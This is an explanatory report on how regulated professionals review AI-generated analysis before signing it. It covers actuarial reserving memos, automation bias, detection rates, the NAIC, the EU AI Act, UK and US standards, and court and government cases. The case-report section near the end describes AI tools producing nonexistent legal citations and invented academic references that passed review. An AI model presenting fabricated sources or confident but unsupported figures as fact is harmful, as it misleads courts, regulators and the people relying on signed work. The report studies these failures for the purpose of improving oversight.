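# Reviewing AI-generated analysis as a professional skill: what regulated professions require and how it is taught

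## What it means to review AI-generated analysis

Output review means checking one piece of AI-generated work before a professional relies on it or signs it. The work may be an insurance price, a claims decision, a set of accounts, a legal brief or a radiology report. In regulated professions a named person is responsible for such work, and many organizations now let an AI system produce the draft that this person signs. They usually call this having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve the system's output, or can change it, before it takes effect. An insurer meets that description whether its actuary spends a day rebuilding the numbers or only skims the summary and clicks "approve".

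Reserving illustrates the difference. A reserve is an insurer's estimate of what it still owes for past accidents. Actuaries commonly start from a triangle, a table of claims by accident year and age, and apply the chain-ladder method, which projects recent years forward at the rate older years grew. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes how AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a series of steps, could refresh the data, run chain-ladder and several other methods, compare the results with the last valuation and draft an explanation of the changes. One sample explanation links a 3.2-point rise in IBNR (claims incurred but not yet reported) to larger payments on 2021 accidents. An actuary might receive such a memo a few minutes after the data, find it tidy, with the right vocabulary and a total close to last quarter's,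 and have to decide whether to sign it.

A reviewer can't tell whether an AI-generated analysis is correct from the text alone. Shane Leib, an actuary writing in the AI Bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026), points out that a reserve can be wrong without looking absurd, and that such errors often surface long afterwards, in an audit or a regulatory review. Fluency is also poor evidence of correctness. In *INS-ActBench*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) found that GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored higher than five actuarially trained people on standard knowledge (93.3% against 84.4%) but far lower on long insurance cases (56.3% against 79.6%).

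### Scores and drafts

What the reviewer checks depends on the kind of system that produced the work. A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a score or an estimate, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent or the expected yearly cost of insuring a driver, so the reviewer has almost nothing to read. A fraud score of 0.83 expresses how often claims like this one turn out to be fraudulent, so it is hardly right or wrong for a single claim. The reviewer instead checks whether the inputs describe the claim correctly, whether the claim resembles the ones in the training data, and whether she knows something that the model was not given. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* (2024), a non-binding discussion paper, gives the example of a model that grades cracks in photographs of buildings, which should give no grade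 to a photograph of an elephant. Most misfits in insurance are harder to spot, and the model still returns a score for them.

A generative system writes text, code or calculations in response to an instruction, which gives the reviewer plenty to read, perhaps too much. Any sentence may contain a fabrication (commonly called a hallucination), which is a source, fact or figure that the system invented. Code can run without error messages and still compute the wrong thing. The Academy's paper, later reprinted in its magazine Contingencies, therefore suggests that actuaries consider whether to validate the code, its results, or both.

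Agents are also difficult to review because two runs on similar files may follow different steps. Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, reports a demonstration by Xuan You in which an agent finds items such as the evaluation date in messy loss data, despite typos and differences in format, and chooses its next step based on what its tools have returned. The reviewer therefore needs a log of the steps as well as the answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February's *International AI Safety Report*, still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems. The reserving memo needs both sorts of check because a conventional statistical method produced its numbers and a language model wrote the explanation of why they changed.

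### What validation and peer review leave undone

Model validation means testing an AI system or statistical model as a whole, before and during use. The Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies describe the process in full in their non-enforceable *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validators check whether the design makes sense, compare outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring as conditions change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get things changed.

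Validation shows how often a model is wrong but not which outputs are wrong. If a claims model is wrong 3 times in 100, finding those three is the job of output review. But a reviewer who sees one output at a time will rarely notice that a model is slowly getting worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They call it real-time oversight when a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, and systemic oversight when a designer watches for decline over many cases.

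This division of labour is less reliable for generative systems. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance on the grounds that they are novel and changing fast. The Academy's paper in Contingencies argues instead that generative AI is a model, so the profession's modelling standard applies to it. Either way, an actuary reviewing a chatbot's memo may have no validation report, and would then have to rely entirely on her own check of that memo.

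Reviewing AI-generated analysis differs from peer review, although peer review looks closer to the task and many actuaries will probably rely on it by habit. A reviewer who knows the colleague who drafted a memo may know, for example, that he is careful with data but too optimistic about late claims. She can ask him why he left out 2020, and he can report a decision he actually made. An AI system will also give a reason, but it generates that answer when asked, and the answer may not describe how the figure was produced. A colleague's prose is often rough where he was unsure, and a generated draft tends to lack those signs. In the same bulletin from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, Dave Dillon lists failures leaders should expect, including a confident tone that masks weak assumptions and results that change when the prompt or the model version changes. After a version change,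 a reviewer who relies on reputation may know last quarter's system well but be looking at the work of a different one.

### The steps of a review

Before she reads the draft, she considers whether the task suited the tool. According to the discussion paper in Contingencies, that includes whether a simpler model would have been enough and whether the training data fits the intended use. The paper also warns that an actuary who could not do the work without AI is probably not qualified to do it with AI. Leib would let AI work freely on things like formatting change logs, but would use it only as a cross-check when setting assumptions. If the memo's assumptions came only from the system, she can send it back without reviewing it further.

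Next she traces inputs and claims to their sources: the triangle to the claims database, each quoted figure to the document it came from. She also has to check that each source supports the claim, which is harder than confirming that the source exists. Simon Hatzesberger and Iris Nonneman tested language models on insurers' annual reports for the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's bulletin. They found that smaller models sometimes mixed up the credit ratings of a holding company and its insurance subsidiaries even when given the correct passage. A reviewer who confirmed only that the report and page existed would have accepted those answers.

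Then she recomputes the result or estimates it independently, which need not mean redoing everything. Contingencies mentions comparing the output with known benchmarks, historical data or a more transparent model, approximating it with a simple proxy model, and changing the inputs to see whether it moves sensibly. For the reserving memo, she might run chain-ladder by hand on two accident years, or multiply premium by a typical loss ratio to see whether the total is roughly right. It also cautions against checking one generative tool with another, since both may miss the same errors.

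In judge-first review, the reviewer records her own answer before seeing the AI system's, so that it cannot influence hers. Yulia Nechay and Ben Zickel, also writing in the bulletin, propose something similar for reserving: actuaries keep their usual process, a machine-learning system runs in parallel on the same data, and the actuaries investigate any material difference. (Both work for PredicTri, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in the idea.) This approach saves the actuary little time on the estimate itself.

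Looking for what is missing is harder than any of this, because nothing on the page shows the omission. Suppose claims staff used to pay half of an accident year's total in the first twelve months, so the chain-ladder method doubles first-year payments to estimate the total. This year they cleared a backlog and paid 60%. If true claims are £10 million, the method doubles £6 million and projects £12 million. Every number in the memo traces correctly to its source and the arithmetic is right, but the reserve is £2 million too high. An actuary who has talked to the claims department would know about the backlog. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* acknowledges that agents may concentrate on changes that statistics can detect and miss operational ones that an experienced reserving actuary would see.

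Finally, the reviewer accepts, amends or rejects the draft and records why. A useful record lists what she checked, what she changed and what she accepted without checking. Without it, neither an auditor nor her employer can tell whether she reviewed the draft or only signed it. All this takes time. Leib calls the extra effort of proving that AI-assisted output is correct "verification debt", and he adds a further debt for explaining why it is correct to people who are entitled to ask.

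### Automation bias

A reviewer can follow all these steps and still miss an error, because the draft has already shaped what she thinks. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Much of the early research was on aircraft cockpits, where psychologists distinguished two kinds of error.

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from the system. For example, the memo recommends a growth factor that is too low, and the actuary signs it despite having a note from the claims department that contradicts it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the memo highlights three accident years as unusual, and the actuary investigates those carefully but doesn't look at a fourth year, where the problem is. The two errors probably need different remedies. More scepticism about what the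 memo says might prevent the first, but it does little to prevent the second, because the memo didn't flag the fourth year.

Besides bias, errors can get through because the reviewer could not have found them under any conditions. Verification capacity is the ability of an organization's staff to detect a specified error without the automated aid. It can be low because nobody there ever learned the method, or because of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A firm that treats every missed error as a lapse of attention will misdiagnose these cases.

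### Counting what reviewers catch

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong and decides when there is enough evidence to step in. Two numbers describe how well she does. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that she identifies as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly flags. Take 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong:

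| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct outputs | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

She catches 30 of the 40 errors, a detection rate of 75%, and misses ten. She also flags 48 of the 960 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 5%, so more than half of her 78 flags are on correct work. Her review is still worthwhile because it reduces the error rate from 4% of all outputs to about 1.1% of those she passes.

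Overall accuracy hides this. She judged 942 of the 1,000 outputs correctly (30 plus 912), while a colleague who approves everything unread judges 960 correctly and catches no errors. The detection rate alone is also misleading, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging every output, and a person who flags 5% of outputs at random will catch about 5% of the errors. Greater suspicion raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Only better knowledge or information raises detection without raising false alarms.

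As the tools improve, a smaller share of the reviewer's flags are correct. If only 4 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer, with the same two rates, catches 3 of them and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one in eighteen of her flags is correct. She would reasonably learn from experience that her doubts are usually mistaken, which could make her less likely to flag the errors she is there to catch.

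In live work, nobody knows the total number of errors, because no one noticed the ones that passed. To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, researchers and employers need seeded errors, which are mistakes they deliberately place in material to train or test reviewers.

### Three views of the reviewer's job

Many in the actuarial profession see output review as an old duty applied to a new tool. The discussion paper in Contingencies concludes that generative AI "has not changed our professional standards", and in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Professionalism in the Age of AI*, Yeung, who worked on that paper, says, "Technology may change, but our responsibility to serve the public interest does not." Actuaries already check the work of juniors and the output of models they did not build, so they are used to reviewing work that is not their own. It is hard to dispute that their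 responsibility is unchanged, but whether their existing skills are enough can be tested. If they are, competent professionals who take their usual care should catch most of the errors that matter without special preparation.

Others think that reviewing AI output is a distinct skill that has to be taught and examined. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight increasingly requires AI-specific competencies, such as understanding how models behave and go wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. If this view is right, long experience in reserving would only weakly predict how well a reviewer detects AI errors, and a course should measurably improve detection. However, the typical errors change with each generation of models, so a skill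 built on last year's errors may become outdated.

The remaining view is that individual review is not enough, and that safety has to come from the design of the process. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) repeats the old irony that developers build many of these systems to outperform fallible experts, and organizations then appoint the same experts to supervise them. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance, and that a badly designed arrangement leaves a person responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so. Durkin, in *A human in the loop*, worries that insurers can now build models faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Still, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors,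 so individual review does sometimes work. If the process matters most, detection rates should depend more on workload, time and the order in which reviewers see things than on who does the reviewing.

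## What laws and professional standards ask of the reviewer

Most laws and professional standards still hold the insurer or the professional who signs responsible for AI-assisted work. They are less clear about who must check the output, what competence that person needs, and how her employer could prove she has it. They also differ in force. A statute binds everyone it covers, and a professional standard binds members of the profession. A regulator's bulletin usually explains how the regulator interprets existing statutes. A discussion paper is not binding, though a disciplinary panel may well consult it.

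### Insurance regulation in the United States

The states regulate insurance in the US, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model texts that each state can adopt. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI systems. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq from autumn 2026, roughly half the states have adopted it and Colorado is the only one to have imposed new requirements by legislation.

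The bulletin creates no new law. States use it to tell insurers that they expect a written programme for governing AI and that existing insurance law still applies. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* summarizes a March 2026 issue brief in which the NAIC repeated that an insurer's legal duties are the same whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor makes the decision. Under the bulletin, insurers assessing a system's risk should consider how much people take part in the final decision, but it doesn't specify a job title or minimum qualification for the reviewer. Jon Godfread, North Dakota's insurance commissioner, says the company and its board are ultimately responsible, as Nibbelin reports in *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance*. Some state legislators want to require a human in the loop by law. Nibbelin adds that this is a point of friction with the federal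 government, which wants uniform rules.

Examiners can use the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* to find out whether an insurer's AI programme works in practice. It is a set of optional questionnaires that accompany the existing examination handbooks. Twelve states piloted it during 2026. Some built the questions into scheduled examinations and others sent them as an ad hoc questionnaire, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. The NAIC then released version 5.0 for comment on 31 August 2026, noting that its questions about an insurer's AI programme create no new requirements for the programme.

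Several questions in version 5.0 bear on output review. For any system that directly affects consumers, the insurer should explain whether a human is in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, and how staff find and resolve errors. Examiners can also ask whether people independent of the developers test the system, and how the company trains employees to use AI. Perhaps the most useful question is whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system. An insurer that has let go of the people who used to settle claims may have nobody left who would recognize a bad settlement. A company could answer all of these questions truthfully without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

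Version 7.0 is more demanding about the reviewer. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) lists what examiners would consider:

- whether the reviewer can in practice overturn a decision, change it or refer it upwards, and whether the insurer's records show reviewers doing so
- whether she has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the AI tool performs
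- whether the review process supports effective oversight, which the insurer can show with measures such as override and escalation rates

Examiners would request documents as well as ask questions, so that they need not take management's word for how well its controls work. The NAIC's working group did not take up the formal frameworks for evidence that several commenters had proposed. It planned to put version 7.0 forward for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14–17 November 2026. Legal 500's article is dated 18 November but describes the vote as still to come, so version 7.0 is best treated as a draft unless the NAIC's records show that members adopted it. An insurer has to answer the questionnaires because the state already has the power to examine it, and adoption would not make them a statute.

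Override rates are a weak measure of review quality. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who flagged 78 of 1,000 outputs and caught 30 of the 40 errors, overrides everything she flags. Her override rate is 7.8%. A colleague who overrides 78 outputs at random has the same rate but catches about three errors. A rate near zero gives an examiner reason to ask whether anyone reads the outputs, although a very accurate tool would produce the same figure. An examiner would learn more by having an independent expert check a sample of overrides and a sample of approvals.

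The NAIC's work also helps insurers somewhat in deciding which outputs need the most careful review. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* describes a presentation to regulators in August 2026 that listed five considerations: how important the decision is, how much autonomy the system has, whether the insurer can reconstruct and explain what the system did, how quickly the system's behaviour can change, and how much the insurer depends on outside suppliers. The reserving memo would rate fairly high on at least two of these, because the decision is important and a vendor can update the language model between quarters.

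### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains unusually detailed binding provisions on human oversight, but they cover only part of insurance. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The only entry specific to insurance in Annex III is risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The list doesn't include reserving or motor, home and commercial pricing. The Act's recitals, which help to interpret it, also exclude from the high-risk category systems that EU law provides for to detect fraud in financial services or to calculate insurers' capital requirements.

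For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between two parties. Article 14 falls on the provider, the firm that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies
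- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The provider must also enable the reviewer to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. This requirement is modest, because a reviewer can know that people over-rely on computers and still do so herself.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organization that uses the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must give them the support they need. An insurer that builds its own life-pricing model would have both sets of duties. Article 26 is binding, and of all the provisions that apply to insurers, it comes closest to requiring that the reviewer be good at reviewing. However, it doesn't define "necessary". An insurer could point to a qualification, a training record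 or years in the job, and the Act doesn't rank these or require a test. Article 14 contains one numerical rule about review, which applies to remote biometric identification. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must generally confirm it separately. There is no equivalent rule for insurance, and this one doesn't specify how well the two people must check the match.

These duties do not yet apply to insurers. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, including life and health insurance pricing. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, from 2 August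 2028.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader and took effect earlier. From 2 February 2025 it required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. In its 2025 Omnibus proposal, the European Commission sought to remove this duty from firms and have the Commission and member states encourage literacy instead. Insurers should check the amended article before relying on either version. The difference is probably small for output review, since the original article prescribed no test and the Commission's proposal did not change the Article 26 duty to train overseers.

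### EIOPA and the FCA

Most insurance uses of AI fall outside the high-risk category, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on these uses in August 2025. It advises national supervisors on applying existing insurance law, chiefly the Solvency II governance rules and the rules on selling insurance, and adds no new duties. EIOPA expects insurers to make human oversight proportionate to the risk and to give the people involved clear roles and training. A European insurer that uses an agent to draft its reserving memo would therefore look to Solvency II and this opinion, and hardly at all to Article 14.

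In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no rules specific to AI. *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), a briefing for insurers by the law firm TLT, explains which general rules apply. The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, covers automated and human decisions alike. Under the regime for senior managers, a named individual can be personally accountable when an algorithm fails. According to TLT, the FCA has indicated that it expects each firm to identify a senior manager who is accountable for its AI systems. That manager would be accountable for the review of the systems' outputs but is unlikely to carry it out, and the FCA's expectation does not specify who should.

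TLT also draws a lesson from an FCA review of cybersecurity from September 2026. Firms reported that they still depended on specialists to validate what AI tools found, and that the genuine findings could put considerable pressure on the teams who had to fix them. TLT argues that insurers will meet the same bottleneck when a model triages thousands of claims a day, and advises them to map it before they expand. The extension to insurance is TLT's own, but the arithmetic supports it. At five minutes each, 3,000 claims take 250 hours to review, a full day's work for about 33 people. If a firm assigns four reviewers to those claims, most will go through unread, whatever its policy on human oversight requires.

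### Actuarial standards

US actuaries have binding standards, though none is specific to AI. The Code of Professional Conduct requires actuaries to be competent and qualified for their work (Precepts 1 and 2) and to follow the actuarial standards of practice, or ASOPs (Precept 3). Darrell Knapp, a former chair of the board that sets the ASOPs, told the American Academy of Actuaries that four existing ones, on modelling, data quality, risk classification and communications, make "a pretty good set" for work with AI. Actuaries can depart from much of the guidance in these standards if they disclose and justify the departure.

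Two bodies set standards for actuaries in the UK. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets technical standards, including the general standard, TAS 100. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries sets professional standards, including APS X2 on the review of actuarial work. All the standards in the table cover work that actuaries now do with generative AI, though none was written for it.

| Standard | In force since | What it requires that bears on AI output |
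|---|---|---|
| ASOP No. 23, Data Quality (US) | April 2017 | Look for questionable values and inconsistent relationships in data; disclose whether you reviewed the data |
| ASOP No. 41, Actuarial Communications (US) | May 2011 | State how far you relied on other sources, for example whether you checked them for reasonableness |
| ASOP No. 56, Modeling (US) | October 2020 | Understand a model's known weaknesses; validate its output; disclose reliance on models that others built |
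| TAS 100, version 2.0 (UK) | July 2023 | Use models that are fit for purpose, with adequate controls and testing; explain their limitations |
| APS X2 (UK) | July 2015 | Consider whether someone else should review the work, and how independent that person should be |

ASOP No. 56 matters most for the reserving memo, and the Academy's discussion paper in Contingencies works through how it would apply. Because the actuary did not build the language model and probably can't see how it works, the standard requires her to make "a reasonable attempt to have a basic understanding of the model". That requirement is modest, but the requirement to validate is stricter. She must support her conclusions with sufficient testing and analysis, so she can't defend an unvalidated figure by saying that the model produced it. She uses her professional judgment to decide how much testing is sufficient, but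 the paper warns against picking only favourable tests and against skipping checks because the output looks reasonable.

ASOP No. 23 defines data as numerical, census or classification information and excludes general or qualitative information. If an agent pulls paid claims from a database, the actuary has to consider whether those figures are appropriate and consistent. If the agent also summarizes what the claims department said about a backlog, the standard doesn't cover the summary, even though it might change the reserve more than any single figure. The actuary would still have to check the summary under her general duty of skill and care. The discussion paper also recommends validating AI-generated data every time the system refreshes it, because a clean review this quarter doesn't show that next quarter's data will be sound.

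The standards also give some words precise meanings that a generated draft can blur. Michelle Iarkowski, who sits on one of the standards board's committees, points out that "significant" and "material" have many synonyms in ordinary English but a specific meaning in actuarial disclosures. A language model that replaces either word with a synonym for variety may change what the actuary is certifying. A reviewer from outside the profession would hardly notice the change, which is a practical reason to require a qualified reviewer.

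The discussion paper warns that someone unqualified to do a task without AI is probably unqualified to do it with AI. This warning deserves more weight than its non-binding status suggests, because it ties the reviewer's competence to her ability to do the work herself, and so comes close to requiring that she be able to verify the analysis. The formal qualification requirements test that ability less directly. Under the US Qualification Standards, an actuary who signs a statement of actuarial opinion generally needs the required education, three years of responsible experience and 30 hours of relevant continuing education a year. An actuary can meet all of these without having estimated a reserve by hand in the past decade.

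Actuaries often judge whether work is reasonable by questioning the staff who prepared it. Tim Geddes, a member of the US profession's disciplinary board, expects finding a way to do the same with AI tools to be "a significant professionalism challenge". The standards require actuaries to judge whether work is reasonable but don't explain how to do so when the data arrives almost finished.

### Auditors

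Auditing standards address overreliance on technology more directly. International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised), which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022, makes the engagement partner responsible for the quality of the audit and for ensuring that the team has the competence and time to do it. Its explanatory material lists automation bias among the biases that can impair an auditor's scepticism. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standard, also published questions and answers on overreliance on technology in 2021, but these add no requirements.

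The FRC, which regulates auditors and sets actuarial standards in the UK, published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, with an example of a tool and advice on how to document one. At the same time, it reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools and found that they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. These firms have specialist technology teams, so smaller firms are unlikely to be doing better.

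Whether a reviewer is competent also depends on which part of the work she is checking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) uses the example of a bank's expected credit losses. If the bank has already approved the loan data, scenarios and model settings, calculating the allowance is mechanical, and a reviewer can check it by recomputing. If management disputes the economic forecast and wants to adjust the model's result, the reviewer has to decide which of several defensible assumptions is best supported. A careful junior could probably do the first check, but the second needs an experienced accountant. The paper's scheme is an untested proposal in a preprint, but it suggests that a rule requiring "a competent person" to review "the output" may not be specific enough when a single document contains both kinds of work.

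### Lawyers and doctors

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, applies its model ethics rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and lawyers are bound by their own state's rules, but most states follow the model rules closely. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the AI tools they use can and can't do, but needn't become experts in them. Managers must set clear policies and make sure that staff get training. Lawyers must check citations and correct any errors before filing anything in court, and some who didn't have faced sanctions.

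The opinion goes further than most texts on how much checking is enough, which it says depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large number of long contracts may not need to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set by comparing its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate. In effect, she validates the model on a sample instead of reviewing all its output. This seems a sensible use of time, but the opinion does not specify how large the sample should be or how accurate the summaries must be. A tool that gets one contract in twenty wrong has about a one-in-five chance of passing a test of 30 without an error. If the lawyer then used it on 2,000 contracts, she would be relying on around 100 bad summaries.

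In medicine, some laws specify who the reviewer must be. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers and health plans that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make that decision. The statute matches the reviewer to the task much more closely than the Model Bulletin requires of other insurers. The federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 instead addresses the software's design. It exempts certain software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Neither law requires evidence that clinicians actually catch wrong recommendations.

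### Whether any text sets a measured standard

None of these texts sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for reviewers of AI output. Several contain numbers that measure other things. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate the system is, but that figure describes the system before anyone reviews its output. Continuing-education rules set required hours of training. Insurance examiners use materiality, the dollar amount above which an error would change their view of the insurer's finances. NAIC's *Summary of Changes* (2026) explains that under version 5.0 a company could apply its own threshold as long as it disclosed it to the regulator. Materiality helps decide which errors a reviewer has to catch, but it doesn't set the share of them she must find.

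Regulators have some good reasons to rely on general duties of care rather than a required detection rate. A required rate would be hard to enforce without deliberately planted errors. A single rate would also suit some tasks badly, because missing one fabricated citation in a brief is different from missing one odd claim among thousands. General duties adapt more easily as the tools change. The drawback is that a court or regulator often decides what care required only after something has gone wrong.

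A narrower standard might still be possible. An insurer could require its reserving reviewers to find nine out of ten seeded errors above the materiality threshold, while wrongly flagging no more than one correct item in twenty. Testing people in post is not new, since pilots and reactor operators already have to practise and pass regular checks. However, ten errors are too few for a reliable test. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors on average would find at least nine out of ten about a quarter of the time, by luck. With 40 seeded errors and a pass mark of 36, her chance of passing falls below 2%, but somebody has to write 40 realistic errors and replace them when a new version of the tool starts making different ones.

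Huang and colleagues distinguish between requiring a responsible human signatory, which a profession can simply impose, and whether a particular form of review improves the resulting judgment, which is an empirical question. This distinction applies well beyond accounting. Legislators and standard-setters have mostly dealt with the signatory requirement. An insurer that wants to know whether its reviewers would catch the backlog in the reserving memo will have to test them itself, because no regulator requires it to find out.

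## Case reports of AI errors that passed review

Courts, journalists and government departments have documented many AI errors in work that a professional signed or an organization published. Their reports show in some detail how review fails. Sometimes nobody checks the output (absent review), and sometimes a person approves it without the time or the means to check it (nominal review). The two look alike from outside because somebody's name is on the work either way, but an employer would have to fix them differently.

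### Invented authorities in court

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) covers two English cases that the court heard together. In the first, the judges had the lawyers' internal emails and notes, so they could work out who had read what.

That case began when a man challenged Haringey council for not housing him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. His barrister, who was still in training, signed a document citing five cases that don't exist. One of them, El Gendi, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. The document also stated that the law required the council to house him during the review, but the statute provides only that the council "may" do so.

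Haringey Law Centre, which had hired the barrister, did not routinely check barristers' citations. The council's solicitor looked for the five cases and wrote to the law centre twice in February 2025 to say he couldn't find them. The barrister then drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors". The law centre's solicitor approved it after asking for "me" and "I" to become "we". He still thought the errors were small slips in the references, although he already had a letter stating plainly that the cases did not exist. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and the High Court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

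Nobody has established that AI produced these citations. The barrister denied using it, though she later said she might have read AI-generated summaries in her search results without realizing what they were. The court saw only two explanations: she had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. It considered that either would be contempt of court, but it did not start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of open questions about how others had trained and supervised her.

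The second case, Al-Haroun, involved a claim for £89.4 million. The client did his own legal research with publicly available AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading them. Many of the other 27 cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for, so checking only that each case existed would have missed many of the errors. According to the solicitor's side, a barrister had also seen the documents and advised against the application, but did not mention the fake cases. A judge's assistant eventually went through the list of citations.

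The Bar Council and the solicitors' regulator had both published guidance on invented citations well before these lawyers' cases, and the High Court concluded that guidance alone is not enough. In future cases, the court expects to ask what heads of chambers and managing partners have done to make sure that people follow the guidance.

An appendix to the judgment describes an American lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, in which lawyers at K&L Gates received AI-generated research and did not check it. When the judge questioned part of it, they removed the two citations he had raised and refiled the brief with about half a dozen errors still in it. This resembles an error of omission, because the lawyers treated his two examples as the full list, although a judge had flagged the errors rather than a computer.

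Penalties in 2026 have not always been heavy. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," the judge wrote, but he granted part of the lawyer's motion. A win is poor evidence that anyone checked the brief. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such cases, told AFP that some lawyers win despite the fabrications because they were right on the merits.

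### Reports that passed several approvals

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to write an independent assurance report on the computer system behind its rules for penalizing people on welfare. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that it contained three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

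Neither the firm nor the department appears to have found the errors before publication. A welfare academic noticed them and told a journalist, according to emails that DEWR later released, and the department then asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the same day. On 27 August the journalist followed up with questions about the court cases Deloitte had cited, as DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* shows. It is unclear who at Deloitte was responsible for checking the references. Presumably nobody looked up the invented ones, since a search would have failed to find them.

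DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes the revised version of 26 September as making "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". But Tadros and Karp compared the versions and found more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes, along with a rewritten reference list. Deloitte (2025) apologized in writing to the head of the department on 14 October. CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the roughly A$440,000 contract. In February 2026 DEWR replaced the report again to correct further errors in the version Deloitte had revised under press scrutiny.

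South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March and 1 April 2026, according to Nozulela's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026), and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited were fictitious (ITWeb, 2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced on 26 April that he was withdrawing the draft, and formally did so in June. He promised to hold those responsible to account. "The most plausible explanation is that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification," he said, as quoted in Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). This explanation is likely but has not been proven.

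Looking up a small sample of the references would probably have exposed the problem. DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) puts the share of fictitious academic references at 10% or more. At 10%, someone who looked up 20 references at random would have had about an 88% chance of finding at least one fake, which would have justified checking the rest. An official could look up 20 references in an afternoon without knowing anything about AI policy. Cabinet ministers can't reasonably be expected to do this themselves, and they probably assumed that the department had.

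### Cigna's PxDx claims system

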